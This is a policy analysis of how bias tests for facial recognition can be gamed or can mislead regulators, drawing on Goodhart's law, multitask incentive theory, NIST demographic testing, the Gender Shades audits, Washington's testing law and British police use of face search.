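The simplest kind, called regressional, comes from luck. A test score is partly true quality and partly noise, so a regulator who picks the highest scorers also picks some systems that were lucky. Suppose both parts follow a bell curve and the variance of true quality is four times that of the noise. Systems that score 10 points above the mean will then have a true quality only 8 points above it, on average. No inexact measure can avoid this, but it only means that the chosen systems are somewhat worse than their scores suggest.

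The extremal mechanism appears when scores move outside the range in which people first checked the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of instruments that read too low once the wind exceeds what they were built for. Similarly, a test on clear portraits may rank face recognition systems well while the systems still make many mistakes. Once the best systems rarely fail on portraits, the small remaining differences may be a poor guide to which works best on blurred street video.

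In the causal mechanism, the regulator's action breaks the link between the score and what it is meant to measure. If a teacher coaches students in how to take tests, their scores can rise on two different tests without becoming a better measure of what the students know. A regulator that gave vendors sample images to help them prepare could cause the same problem.

Gaming by firms is an example of the adversarial mechanism, which involves another party with different aims. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Catching cheats is only a partial remedy, because luck, unfamiliar conditions and a regulator's own mistakes would distort scores even if every firm were honest.

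Optimizing an imperfect measure can still improve the true goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call the effect benign when the score becomes steadily less informative but the true goal keeps improving. They prove that this happens when the goal and the error in the score both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error. Strathern is then right that the measure stops being a good measure, but the policy still works. They also give an example in which very large errors are fairly common and tend to occur where true quality is low, so selecting for ever higher scores drives true quality down toward its minimum.

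Their results don't cover firms that deliberately exploit the measure. A trick that raises the score enormously without improving quality would resemble the harmful case, so a regulator should worry more about an occasional huge false gain than about many small inaccuracies.

### When effort moves to the measured task

A rule can also do damage when the measure is accurate and nobody tries to manipulate it. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed a worker who has two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. If an hour on either task is equally tiring, any bonus for the measured task draws all the worker's effort to it, because an hour on the other earns no bonus. An employer who needs both tasks done may do better to pay a flat wage. In their best-known example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores spend less time encouraging curiosity.

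The best size for the bonus depends on whether the tasks compete. Leaving aside the worker's dislike of risk, the best bonus for the measured task in their model is B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂). B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. The fraction shows how far effort on one task makes the other harder. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8 and the fraction is one half, the best bonus is 6. If the tasks do not affect each other, the best bonus is 10. If work on one makes the other easier and the fraction is minus one half, the best bonus is 14.

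A developer with a fixed number of engineers is in a similar position. If a law measures the accuracy gap between groups on clear portraits, but not how well the system handles poor images or how quickly it deletes the faces of passers-by, engineers will move from the unmeasured work to the measured work unless the company hires more of them. Some work may help with both, since a more varied set of training photographs could narrow the gap on portraits and also improve results on street video. But deleting faces sooner does not improve accuracy, so the rule gives the firm no reason to do it and may take staff away from it. This strengthens the fourth premise, because a rule about the gap can reduce the effort a firm puts into addressing the other objections.

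### Random mixes of failing systems

Setting a minimum standard for each group prevents a firm from complying by treating the best-served group as badly as the worst-served. But suppose a law requires at least 90 percent accuracy for each of two groups, and a company has two systems that both fail this requirement.

| | Accuracy for group 1 | Accuracy for group 2 | Meets the 90 percent floor? |
|---|---|---|---|
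| System A | 98% | 84% | No |
| System B | 84% | 98% | No |
| A or B at random, half the time each | 91% | 91% | Yes |

The company can comply by tossing a coin for each case, without improving either system. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) prove in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* that this possibility limits what one kind of regulation can achieve. In their model, a provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a license, which lets it earn an amount that depends on its test results, up to a cap. The regulator wants licenses under which every provider that breaks the rule expects to lose money and stays out, while every provider that complies can find a license that makes a profit. Such licenses can exist only if every random mix of failing systems also fails. If that holds and the set of failing systems includes its own borderline cases, they always exist.

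A mix of systems earns the average of what its parts would earn. Suppose the entry fee is 15 and, under the most generous license on offer, a company can expect to earn 14 with system A or 12 with system B. It would stay out with either one. With an equal mix it can expect to earn 13, so it would still stay out, even though the mix meets the floor. To let the mix in, the regulator would have to offer a license on which A or B could also make a profit. An honest company whose only system scores 91 percent for both groups has the same problem if the regulator sees only each person's group and whether the answer was right, because the regulator can't tell its results from those of the mix.

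A floor on average accuracy passes this check, since no mix of two systems that each average below 90 percent can reach 90 percent. A limit on the gap in either direction fails it, because an equal mix of a system that favors group 1 by 14 points and one that favors group 2 by 14 points has no gap. Singh and colleagues warn that checklists usually fail too, because failing any one item breaks the rule, but a mix of systems that fail different items may pass them all.

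They suggest two ways around the problem, and both have drawbacks. The regulator can treat every mix of failing systems as a failure, but this would shut out the honest company whose system is right 91 percent of the time for both groups. In a simulation, this stricter approach kept out a provider that chose at random among three banned systems, whereas a regulator that checked the provider against each banned system separately gave it a license. Alternatively, the regulator can set the floor on a weighted average of the groups' accuracy, which makes the rule enforceable but gives up the protection that the separate floors were meant to provide. With equal weights, system A would pass on its own with an average of 91 percent, although it is right only 84 percent of the time for group 2.

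The coin toss serves the law's purpose if legislators wanted to limit each group's errors, but evades it if they wanted companies to build a system that works for everyone. Singh and colleagues describe the toss as a way to bypass regulation "without genuinely improving their underlying models". It doesn't improve the models, but people in both groups do get the right answer 91 percent of the time. Compared with system A alone, group 2 gains 7 percentage points and group 1 loses 7.

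If the company chooses a system at random for each case, everyone faces the same odds over time. If it permanently assigns each customer to one system, half of each group always gets 84 percent, which the group average hides. A random choice is also hard to defend to someone whom system A rejected and system B would have accepted. If the company knew which group each person belonged to, it could send group 1 to system A and group 2 to system B and reach 98 percent for both, but that would mean openly treating people differently by group. A company that mixed the systems only during the regulator's tests and then sold system A alone would be cheating, much like a carmaker that uses a defeat device, software that cuts a car's emissions only during a test.

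The theorem also rests on several assumptions. The regulator sees only a system's results, not its code or training data. Providers know how good their own systems are, care only about expected profit and stay out if they expect a loss. One provider's outcome does not depend on what others do. The fee and the cap on earnings are fixed, and the test cases come from the population that the rule is meant to protect. The standard of success is strict, since wrongly excluding even one compliant provider counts as failure. A real regulator could accept some mistakes, or it could ban random switching between systems and send inspectors to check how many a provider runs.

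## Facial recognition vendors compete on error rates

In 2019 NIST reported that most face recognition algorithms worked better for some demographic groups than for others. It has published error rates by group ever since, and vendors now compete on them as well as on overall accuracy. Several have narrowed the gap by making fewer mistakes about the people their software served worst, as a regulator would hope. But companies have improved mostly at the tasks that outsiders measured, and a good score on clear portraits can be a poor predictor of accuracy on images taken in the street.

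### How NIST measures errors by group

NIST tests facial recognition software on two tasks. In verification, the software checks whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate. In identification, it searches a database for a face, as when police look for a suspect. Vendors submit their algorithms voluntarily, and NIST runs them on photographs it keeps secret, so developers cannot train on them.

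NIST looks for false positives in verification by comparing portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Two sexes, five age groups and five regions make 50 groups. It looks for false negatives by comparing airport photographs with good portraits of the same people. Poor photography causes many false negatives. A camera may underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, or the operator may not adjust it for someone very tall. An airport can sometimes narrow the gap in false negatives between groups with better lighting.

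The identification leaderboard covers only eight groups: men and women born in East Asia, South Asia, West Africa or Eastern Europe. It does not group people by age. NIST fills a database with border-crossing photographs of about 350,000 adults and searches it with visa-style portraits. It measures the false negative rate by searching for people who are in the database, and the false positive rate by searching for people who are not.

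NIST uses region of birth as a proxy for ethnicity, which its records do not include. The agency chose countries with little recent migration between continents, such as Poland, Nigeria and Japan. This makes the groups more distinct, but results for people born in West Africa may not hold for Black Americans.

### How far algorithms still differ

NIST contrasts two algorithms in its December 2025 guide to the leaderboard. One produces false positives for East Asian women at about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women. With the other, no group's rate is more than about three times that of Eastern European women.

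The ratio of 200 matters because the two rates are not both tiny. In *Face Recognition*, a conference talk, NIST's Grother (2026) explained that the agency sets each algorithm's threshold so that about 1 in 500 searches of Eastern European women gives a false match. Two hundred times that rate is 40 percent. With the more even algorithm, the rate for East Asian women would be at most 0.6 percent.

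The makeup of the database accounts for part of the gap. It contains about 94,000 East Asian women but only 28,000 Eastern European and 11,000 West African women, so an East Asian woman has more chances to resemble someone in it. If false matches come mainly from a person's own group and rise in proportion to its size, adjusting for group size lowers the ratio for East Asian women from 200 to roughly 60 and raises the same algorithm's ratio for West African women from 19 to about 50. The algorithm may therefore be almost as bad at telling West African women apart, although its published ratios for the two groups are very different. For the more even algorithm, the mix of people in the database could explain the whole factor of three. NIST warns that the figures are useful for comparing algorithms on this database but do not carry over to other databases.

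Verification results also show large demographic gaps. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* analyzes NIST figures from March 2025. The most accurate algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 50 pairs of West African women over 65, 358 times its rate for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Across the ten most accurate algorithms, the false positive rate was on average about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men. Gaps in false negative rates were much smaller.

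Some of these ratios may be too high. Comparing the best and worst of 50 groups picks out extremes, and the smallest groups have the noisiest figures. Some visa records are also wrong. If one person applies under two names, software that correctly recognizes the face appears to make a false match. The chief scientist of a leading vendor told the federation that in practice his company sees differences of about 1.5 times between racial groups, although he has an interest in reporting a small gap.

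Tests on other photographs also find gaps, though smaller ones, so mistakes in visa records cannot explain the whole problem. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) reports that one system's false match rate was 8.7 times as high for Indian faces, the worst-served group, as for white faces, the best-served. Seven openly available systems had ratios of 2.8 to 3.6 on ordinary photographs and 3.2 to 3.9 at CCTV quality.

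The importance of a ratio between error rates depends on how common the errors are. A system that wrongly matches 1 in 50 pairs from one group is 98 percent accurate for that group, but its error rate for them can still be hundreds of times the rate for another group. A vendor can truthfully advertise the accuracy while a critic truthfully cites the ratio. Even a low error rate can produce regular false alerts when a system makes millions of comparisons. Grother gives the example of a casino that checks 10,000 visitors a day against a list of 500 known cheats. If the software wrongly matches one pair in a million, the casino gets about five false alerts a day. If the rate were 23 times as high, it would get about 115.

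### Fairness as a selling point

In July 2022, NIST published a report on how to summarize demographic differences. By September the French vendor Idemia was advertising its result, saying its algorithm was more than twice as fair as those of its 20 most accurate competitors, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*. A buyer would have to ask which measure Idemia meant, since NIST's current table of false positives has ten, including the ratio of worst to best and separate comparisons by region, sex and age. An algorithm can do well on one measure and badly on another, so several vendors may each have a favorable ranking to advertise.

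In a more recent announcement, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) went further. It described its algorithm as "Top Tier in Fairness" for false positives and said customers could so be confident that they "comply with the most demanding AI regulations in the world". A NIST ranking cannot establish compliance. Grother's talk states that the agency's benchmarks are not certification, and many rules about face recognition concern who may use it and for what. The announcement shows only how a vendor presents a good score. It fits the third premise, that people treat a closed gap as an answer to other objections, only if buyers or officials believe it.

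Idemia's boast has some basis. The Federation of American Scientists looked at eight companies that had each submitted at least four software versions to NIST. It tracked the ratios of false positive rates between West Africans and Eastern Europeans, women and men, and older and younger people. Idemia, Toshiba and the American company ROC reduced all three ratios over time. Those of the Chinese company Sensetime grew, and the other four had mixed results. Publication can help a company that wants to improve, and the chief scientist quoted above said NIST's tests had helped his company find and reduce differences between racial groups. But four years of published fairness scores have not made every leading vendor fairer, perhaps because many buyers care more about overall accuracy.

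### Gender Shades and the companies it named

The best-known public test of bias in face analysis came from outside government. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a study of software that labels a face as male or female. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++. The test photographs showed members of parliament, chosen so that women and darker-skinned people were well represented. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women.

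The researchers sent the results to each company in December 2017 without naming the other two, and named all three publicly in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test that August (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst groups fell from 20.8 points to 1.5 for Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 for Megvii, but only from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM.

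Overall error fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, while errors for lighter-skinned men, already rare, hardly changed, so the companies did not narrow the gap by making their systems worse for that group. The companies could not simply have trained on the study's photographs, because the researchers had not shared them, but the study described its method in enough detail for someone to assemble a similar set.

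Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first study had not named. Amazon's software mislabeled 31.4 percent of darker-skinned women and Kairos's mislabeled 22.5 percent, while neither mislabeled any lighter-skinned men. Public naming seems to have led the named companies to improve, but the comparison can't prove it, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos a year earlier and they may have been improving too.

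How a company counts errors can change its score as much as a new version of its software can. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women in its own replication of the test, while the outside researchers found 17 percent. IBM had counted only labels its software gave with at least 99 percent confidence, so a customer who used every label would have seen the higher figure.

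Companies can also respond by making the next test harder to run. In September 2019 IBM removed face recognition from its publicly available service, and Kairos put its own behind an expensive paywall after researchers had tested it. Removing a flawed product protects the people it would have misclassified, but a paywall mainly keeps out auditors if large customers can still buy it.

### Tasks that nobody had audited

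The follow-up study left open whether companies had become better at face analysis in general or only at gender classification, the task in the news. To find out, Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested software from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on five tasks in October 2019 for their paper *Saving Face* (2020). They used CelebSET, a set of photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of four groups defined by skin tone and gender. Earlier studies had publicly tested Microsoft and Amazon on gender classification, but nobody had publicly tested Clarifai.

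| Gap in accuracy between best and worst group, in percentage points | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Estimating age | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Detecting a smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Finding the face in the picture | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The first row is encouraging evidence for audits. Microsoft's improvement carried over to photographs of different people. Amazon's gap was half a point, compared with 31 points on the parliamentary photographs, less than a year after a published study had named it. Clarifai's gap was still about as wide as Microsoft's had been in the first study. However, developers often train software on pictures of celebrities because so many are available, so all three products may perform better on CelebSET than they would on photographs of strangers.

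The second row suggests that companies reduce the errors that outsiders measure. Microsoft's gap on age estimation was more than 100 times its gap on gender. Holmström and Milgrom's model of a worker with two tasks predicts something like this, since a company criticized publicly for one kind of error has reason to move its engineers to that task.

The result has other possible explanations, and Raji and colleagues say only that it "may imply" this one. Estimating age is harder than labeling gender. Microsoft was right 74 percent of the time on age and 99.9 percent on gender, which leaves almost no room for a gap between groups on gender. The groups in CelebSET also differed in age, with lighter-skinned women averaging 32 and darker-skinned men 41, so a tendency to misjudge older faces could look like a difference by race. Clarifai's smaller gap in age accuracy is not much of an achievement,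 because its age estimates were right only 55 percent of the time overall.

NIST later began publicly testing age estimation as well. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that errors and demographic differences are both falling among the newest algorithms. This is consistent with the idea that firms work on what is measured. It also means a regulator can correct some neglect by adding a test, though only for harms that a test can measure.

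Raji and colleagues draw a stricter conclusion. They think a bad result can justify delaying or stopping the use of a product, but a good result should never be enough to approve it. In their words, a benchmark like CelebSET should be "a very low bar not to be caught tripping over". Companies would then have less incentive to exploit a pass, since passing would only qualify a product for further scrutiny. Vendors would also get less reward for exceeding the minimum, and competition for that reward produced many of the gains since 2018.

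### Washington's testing law

The Washington State Legislature's *Performance differences across subpopulations* (2020), RCW 43.386.050, requires vendors to cooperate with outside testers and gives them ninety days to act on any unfair performance differences the testers find. Vendors choose how to give testers access and do not have to disclose proprietary data.

To help the vendor fix any problem, the law requires testers to disclose their data and methods in enough detail for the vendor to fully reproduce the test. This is fair to a vendor that thinks the testers made a mistake, but it also gives the vendor the photographs on which its software failed. Training on those photographs could raise the vendor's score without improving results for other people. NIST avoids this problem by keeping its photographs secret. This section of the law also does not define how large a difference must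 be to count as unfair, and it does not require a second test to check whether the vendor's plan worked.

Microsoft backed the law and employed the senator who sponsored it, Joe Nguyen, according to Biometric Update's *Washington State restricts facial recognition use with passage of Microsoft-backed law*. Nguyen argued that problems identified in Washington would get fixed for all Americans. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, predicted that the law would "accelerate market forces to address the risk of bias". A Microsoft lobbyist had circulated a draft in Hawaii, and bills in four other states used similar text. Vendors could live with a duty to allow testing more easily than with the moratorium that campaigners wanted, but Smith's prediction could still be right, since the *Gender Shades* companies had responded to public results in the way he described.

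The ACLU of Washington's *ACLU-WA Statement on Insufficient Facial Recognition Regulations (SB 6280) Becoming Law* called the software racially biased and criticized the law for allowing its use with few restrictions. The organization wanted a moratorium so that communities with a history of being targeted could decide "not just how face surveillance technology should be used, but if". A vendor can answer the complaint about bias with a better algorithm, but it can't answer the demand for a say in whether to use the technology at all that way, which is direct evidence for the fourth premise.

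The law also requires agencies to give public notice, hold at least three community meetings and publish an assessment of the effect on civil liberties before they use the technology. Police need a warrant or court order except in emergencies. The ACLU and the state's association of sheriffs and police chiefs both opposed the bill, for essentially opposite reasons. The law does not make a good test result a condition of sale. An agency can deploy software that no outsider has tested yet, so passing a test does not give vendors access to customers who were previously off limits. The testing duty therefore gives vendors less incentive to improve capability than the failed 2019–20 bill, which would have lifted restrictions once the leading systems passed.

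### Whose photographs close the gap

Microsoft improved its results for Black women by balancing its datasets, according to the Federation of American Scientists. This kind of training requires extra photographs, and the people in them often have no say in how they are used.

IBM responded to *Gender Shades* by building a dataset called Diversity in Faces from Flickr photos released under Creative Commons licenses, which allow others to reuse a work. But as Raji and colleagues point out, neither the people who uploaded the photos nor the people in them had agreed to their use in a face recognition dataset. They also describe a startup that made a deal with the government of Zimbabwe, without asking citizens for consent, to access millions of their faces through CCTV, transport security, financial systems and a national database.

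Even with a test set, the group it is meant to help can bear more of the burden of having its pictures used. CelebSET needed equal numbers of Black and white celebrities, but the database it drew on was 82 percent white and 7 percent Black, so a Black celebrity's picture was twice as likely to be included as a white celebrity's.

Leaving people out also harms them, because software trained on few faces like theirs will misidentify them more often. But the people who give up their privacy do not always benefit. A Zimbabwean whose face helps a vendor improve its ranking may never use the product, or may encounter it only as a more effective surveillance camera. A rule that requires smaller gaps in error rates without governing how companies collect data encourages this kind of collection.

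Computer-generated faces might reduce the need for real ones in testing. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* measured errors on synthetic faces and then checked them against real ones. For one system, the groups ranked in a similar order on both sets, with a correlation of 0.75, though the plausible range was wide, from 0.36 to 0.93. The correlation fell to 0.57 on images made to resemble CCTV stills. Synthetic faces could help to screen software, but they cannot yet replace a test on real people.

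### The industry's case

Vendors have a good argument that competition has made face recognition much better. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the best verification algorithm missed true matches a third as often in 2025 as in 2020. For searches of a mugshot database, the best algorithm's miss rate fell by a factor of five, to about one in 2,000. Grother calls the gains "broad" and "durable". In his talk he compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, but one from 2024 and one from 2025 matched them strongly.

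Vendors probably didn't achieve these gains by gaming the test. The test photographs are secret, and NIST compares misses at a fixed false positive rate, so a vendor cannot improve its score just by moving the threshold. This is the most favorable form of premise 2, in which companies improve their scores by improving the product.

The Security Industry Association's *What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns* argues that competition also addresses bias. An airport needs software that works for travelers from everywhere, so a vendor that trains on a narrow range of faces will lose business. Using NIST results from June 2026, the association reports that each of the top 100 algorithms was more than 99.5 percent accurate for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Of the 100, 99 were least accurate for white men.

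These figures come from US police photographs with reliable labels, which is an advantage over visa records. But "accuracy" here means the share of true matches that the software finds, and the largest differences between groups are in false matches. The association also appears to compare the groups at the same false match rate of about one in a million. A system in ordinary use applies one threshold to everybody, so its false match rate differs between groups, and this comparison omits that difference. The text also mislabels the fixed rate as a false negative rate in several places, although its explanatory note shows that it is a false match rate.

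The association is right that people often misuse *Gender Shades*. The study tested software that labels gender, not software that identifies people, and its 2017 results do not measure how well current systems match faces. The association's other criticism is weaker. It cites IBM's finding of an error rate of only 3.5 percent, but IBM left out the less confident labels.

The trade group also says that better performance "is what is driving widespread adoption" by governments, companies and consumers. If so, the competition that reduces errors also spreads the technology. This is the capability incentive that worries critics of surveillance, but people who want quicker passport checks and fewer wrongful arrests would see wider use of better software as progress. Few of Virginia's police adopted face recognition even when the law allowed it, which suggests that accuracy alone is not enough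 to drive adoption.

### Scores on portraits and results on the street

Laboratory scores overstate how well the software works in difficult conditions. Grother says face recognition works within a "capture envelope", a range of poses, lighting, sharpness and other conditions, and that accuracy falls outside it. The Federation of American Scientists cites a leading algorithm that misses about one match in 500 when it compares mugshots, but about one in 30 when it compares pictures from a self-service kiosk with visa photographs. Kiosk pictures are still much easier to match than those from a street camera.

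Poor images can increase wrong matches as well as missed ones. Grother shows that software can give high similarity scores to very low-resolution pictures of two different people. A police force that relies on tests on portraits may therefore underestimate the risk of stopping the wrong person. This can happen even if vendors don't cheat. It is an example of Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal mechanism, in which a measure becomes unreliable outside the conditions where people checked it.

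Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) add in *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* that NIST's largest test database has 12 million faces, while some services search hundreds of millions, which creates more chances of a false match. They also cite a review of trials by London's Metropolitan Police that could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct. Those trials took place before 2020, so they are weak evidence about current software, but they show how far results can fall below a laboratory score. Better field data would settle much of the argument, and the researchers want police forces and companies to give outsiders secure access to it.

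Some failures have more to do with the user than the algorithm. US police arrested Christopher Gatlin for an assault after software matched him to a grainy image of a hooded, partly hidden face. He spent 17 months in jail for a crime he did not commit, and police later admitted improperly steering the victim toward identifying him. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to look for shoplifters, mainly in disproportionately non-white communities. It filled its database with poor images and did not teach staff that the software could be wrong. Employees confronted innocent customers and searched an 11-year-old girl. The Federal Trade Commission's complaint focused largely on the company's choices, which a test of the algorithm would not have covered. The agency barred Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years.

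## Bias tests and the spread of facial recognition in British policing

British police have searched stored photographs with facial recognition for more than a decade. Since September 2024, police chiefs have known that the software makes more mistakes about some groups than others. This makes the system a good case for testing the third premise, that people treat a good test result as an answer to their other objections. If the premise is right, software that passes a bias test should be easier to bring into use than software that fails one. Police kept using the existing software after it did badly on its bias test, and its replacement, which did well, is still not in general use.

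### A search of 19 million photographs

The Police National Database lets forces across the UK share intelligence. It holds about 19 million photographs of people taken into custody, including many who were never charged, as Wilding and Milmo found in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*. An officer can submit a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera, and software from the German company Cognitec returns the photographs that look most like it. A trained operator compares the faces, and an investigator is supposed to find other evidence before acting. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

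The police have a strong case for facial recognition. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifications typically took minutes with the software and around fourteen days without it. In one case, officers arrested a man within 48 hours of his attack on a woman he had followed off a bus, and a court later jailed him for life.

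A wrong match by a live camera can lead police to stop a passer-by. A wrong match in this kind of database search instead puts someone whom police photographed years ago on a list of possible suspects, even though that person may have been nowhere near the crime.

### Wrong matches by group

The Home Office commissioned a test of the software in winter 2023. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how the laboratory used photographs of 401 recruits to search about 180,000 custody images, divided equally among Asian, Black and white women and men. In 3,513 searches the person was in the database, and the software ranked the right photograph first in all but three. In another 3,914 searches the person was not in the database, so any match was wrong. The match threshold determined whether the software reported one.

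| Match threshold | Right person found | Wrong match, everyone | Black women | Black men | Asian people | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 43.7% | 11.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 18.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

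A stricter threshold lowers the false positive rate for every group, and the drop in percentage points is largest for Black women. The difference between the rates for Black women and white people falls from 60 percentage points at a threshold of 0.70 to about 10 at 0.80. But the ratio of the two rates rises from 6 to more than 200, so under a rule that limited the ratio, the safer setting would count as more biased. The ratios are also imprecise. Newspapers reported that Black women got false positives almost 100 times as often as white women, which is correct at 0.80, but the figure for white women is probably based on a single wrong match, although the gap is much too large to be chance.

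At a setting of 0.90, the wrong matches disappear, but the software starts to miss some groups more often than others. It found 99 percent of Asian men but only 83 percent of Black men. A missed match does not harm the person in the picture, who may be a criminal escaping arrest, but it may well matter to the victim.

The laboratory also estimated who would be wrongly listed in practice, which depends on whom the police search for. If they searched equally for all six groups at 0.70, Black women would make up 37 percent of the wrong top matches. If the searches followed the pattern of arrests, the share would fall to 9 percent, although Black women account for only about 1 percent of those arrests. The laboratory concluded that whom the police search for can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does.

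### The threshold goes up and comes down

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher match threshold, which significantly reduced the bias by race, age and gender, according to its own papers. The higher threshold also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 percent to 14 percent. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit", and the council reversed the change the following month, Liberty Investigates reported, citing the documents.

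At 25,000 searches a month, that would be a fall from 14,000 searches with a possible match to 3,500. How much the police lost depends on how many of the missing 10,500 were real leads. The laboratory's results suggest that most were not, because even the strictest setting lost only about 8 percent of the true matches on its good photographs. But a strict threshold would discard more true matches on blurred or badly lit CCTV stills. The published accounts do not include a count of how many possible matches led to a confirmed identification before and after the change, which would show how many real leads were lost.

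Pete Fussey, a criminologist who once reviewed the London police's use of facial recognition, said the reversal raised the question of whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. The forces could answer that a human checks every result and can reject it, so a longer list takes an operator some time, while a missing name may leave a rapist free. That argument is reasonable if the human check works.

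The Home Office and the council refused to tell Liberty Investigates which threshold is now in use. The Home Office says that at the police's setting, the software finds a person who is in the database more than 99 percent of the time. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower. At those thresholds, at least one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned someone else.

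The public and the regulators learned of this more than a year later. The Home Office published the results on December 4, 2025, the day it opened a consultation on a new law for facial recognition. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had found out only the week before. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO called it "disappointing" that no one had told it sooner.

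This episode does not fit the third premise well, because the police did not need to pass a bias test to continue. They had a measured gap and a way to narrow it, but they chose to keep the gap because closing it gave them fewer leads.

### The replacement

When the Home Office released the bad results, it also released good ones for Idemia software it had bought as a replacement. The National Physical Laboratory ran the same test on this software with the same 401 people. According to its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the software made no mistakes of either kind at any threshold from 3052 to 3981 on its own scale.

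When set to avoid all wrong matches on these photographs, the old software missed 8 percent of the right ones, while the new software misses none. At a looser setting that gives wrong matches in 5 percent of searches overall, the new software's rate is still higher for Black women (9.1 percent) than for white women (3.2 percent), but the gap is far smaller in relative terms than the old software's at a similar overall rate.

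The Home Office has made bolder claims about the result over time. In December 2025 it said, accurately, that the new algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation". By November 2026, its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) described the algorithm as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". That description omits the settings, which matter because the laboratory found that, at a threshold strict enough to miss 5 percent of true matches, the software recognized Asian people significantly more often than Black or white people.

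A perfect score is also weak evidence of how the software would perform in harder conditions. The real database holds 19 million photographs, more than 100 times as many as the test's, so false matches are more likely. Suppose the software would wrongly match one search in 4,000 in the test's database at the chosen threshold. The laboratory's test would have a good chance of missing an error that rare. If errors grow in proportion to the database, the rate in the real one would be about one in 40. Poor images would also lower the scores of true matches, so the range of safe thresholds could shrink or vanish. The laboratory warns that police may have to adjust the threshold to the quality of their pictures.

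Upgrading may have been a quicker way to get better software than bias testing. The police were running version 5.5 of Cognitec's product when 5.9 was current, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec says the upgrades between those versions greatly reduced the bias. This is the vendor's own claim, but an upgrade would have been an obvious thing to try in September 2024.

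The Home Office expected to start operational tests of the Idemia software in early 2026. It now says forces can adopt it from 2027.

### What the inspectors found

In the meantime, the Home Office has relied on human checks. In December 2025 it said the police were confident that their training and procedures protected the public from the bias, and it asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to look into this. The laboratory could not have examined these safeguards because its tests excluded what operators do with the results.

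On November 11, 2026, the inspectorate reported that some investigators did not know a match was intelligence rather than evidence, and that some did too little to corroborate a match before acting on it, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they acted inappropriately. Users also submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces.

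These findings weaken the forces' argument for the lower threshold. A long list of possible suspects is fairly safe if everyone who handles it treats it sceptically, but some officers did not. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from database searches, but they can report only the errors they notice, and nobody knows how many people they questioned by mistake. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a vendor's article that cites the inspectorate, reports 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74 percent of which returned at least one possible match.

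Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch called the findings alarming and said that people could become suspects without ever learning why, because police do not log their searches properly. Ben Russell, who leads on the technology for the police chiefs, said the police remained committed to using it ethically and proportionately. Kathryn Stone, one of the inspectors, asked for a clearer law and stronger national standards. Better software would not fix any of the problems her colleagues found with officers' conduct.

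### The plan of November 2026

A week earlier, on November 4, the government had announced a new law that would require independent testing for bias, create a watchdog, and limit when police can use facial recognition. Imagining a perfect system is a way to sort these measures too.

| Part of the plan | Would it restrict a system that made no mistakes? |
|---|---|
| Independent testing for bias by age, gender and race | No, the system would pass |
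| Use must be intelligence-led | Yes, if police need real grounds to expect a wanted person |
| Use must be proportionate | Yes, but how much depends on the definition |
| A watchdog that can seek a court order against a force | Only if the force breaks one of the other rules |
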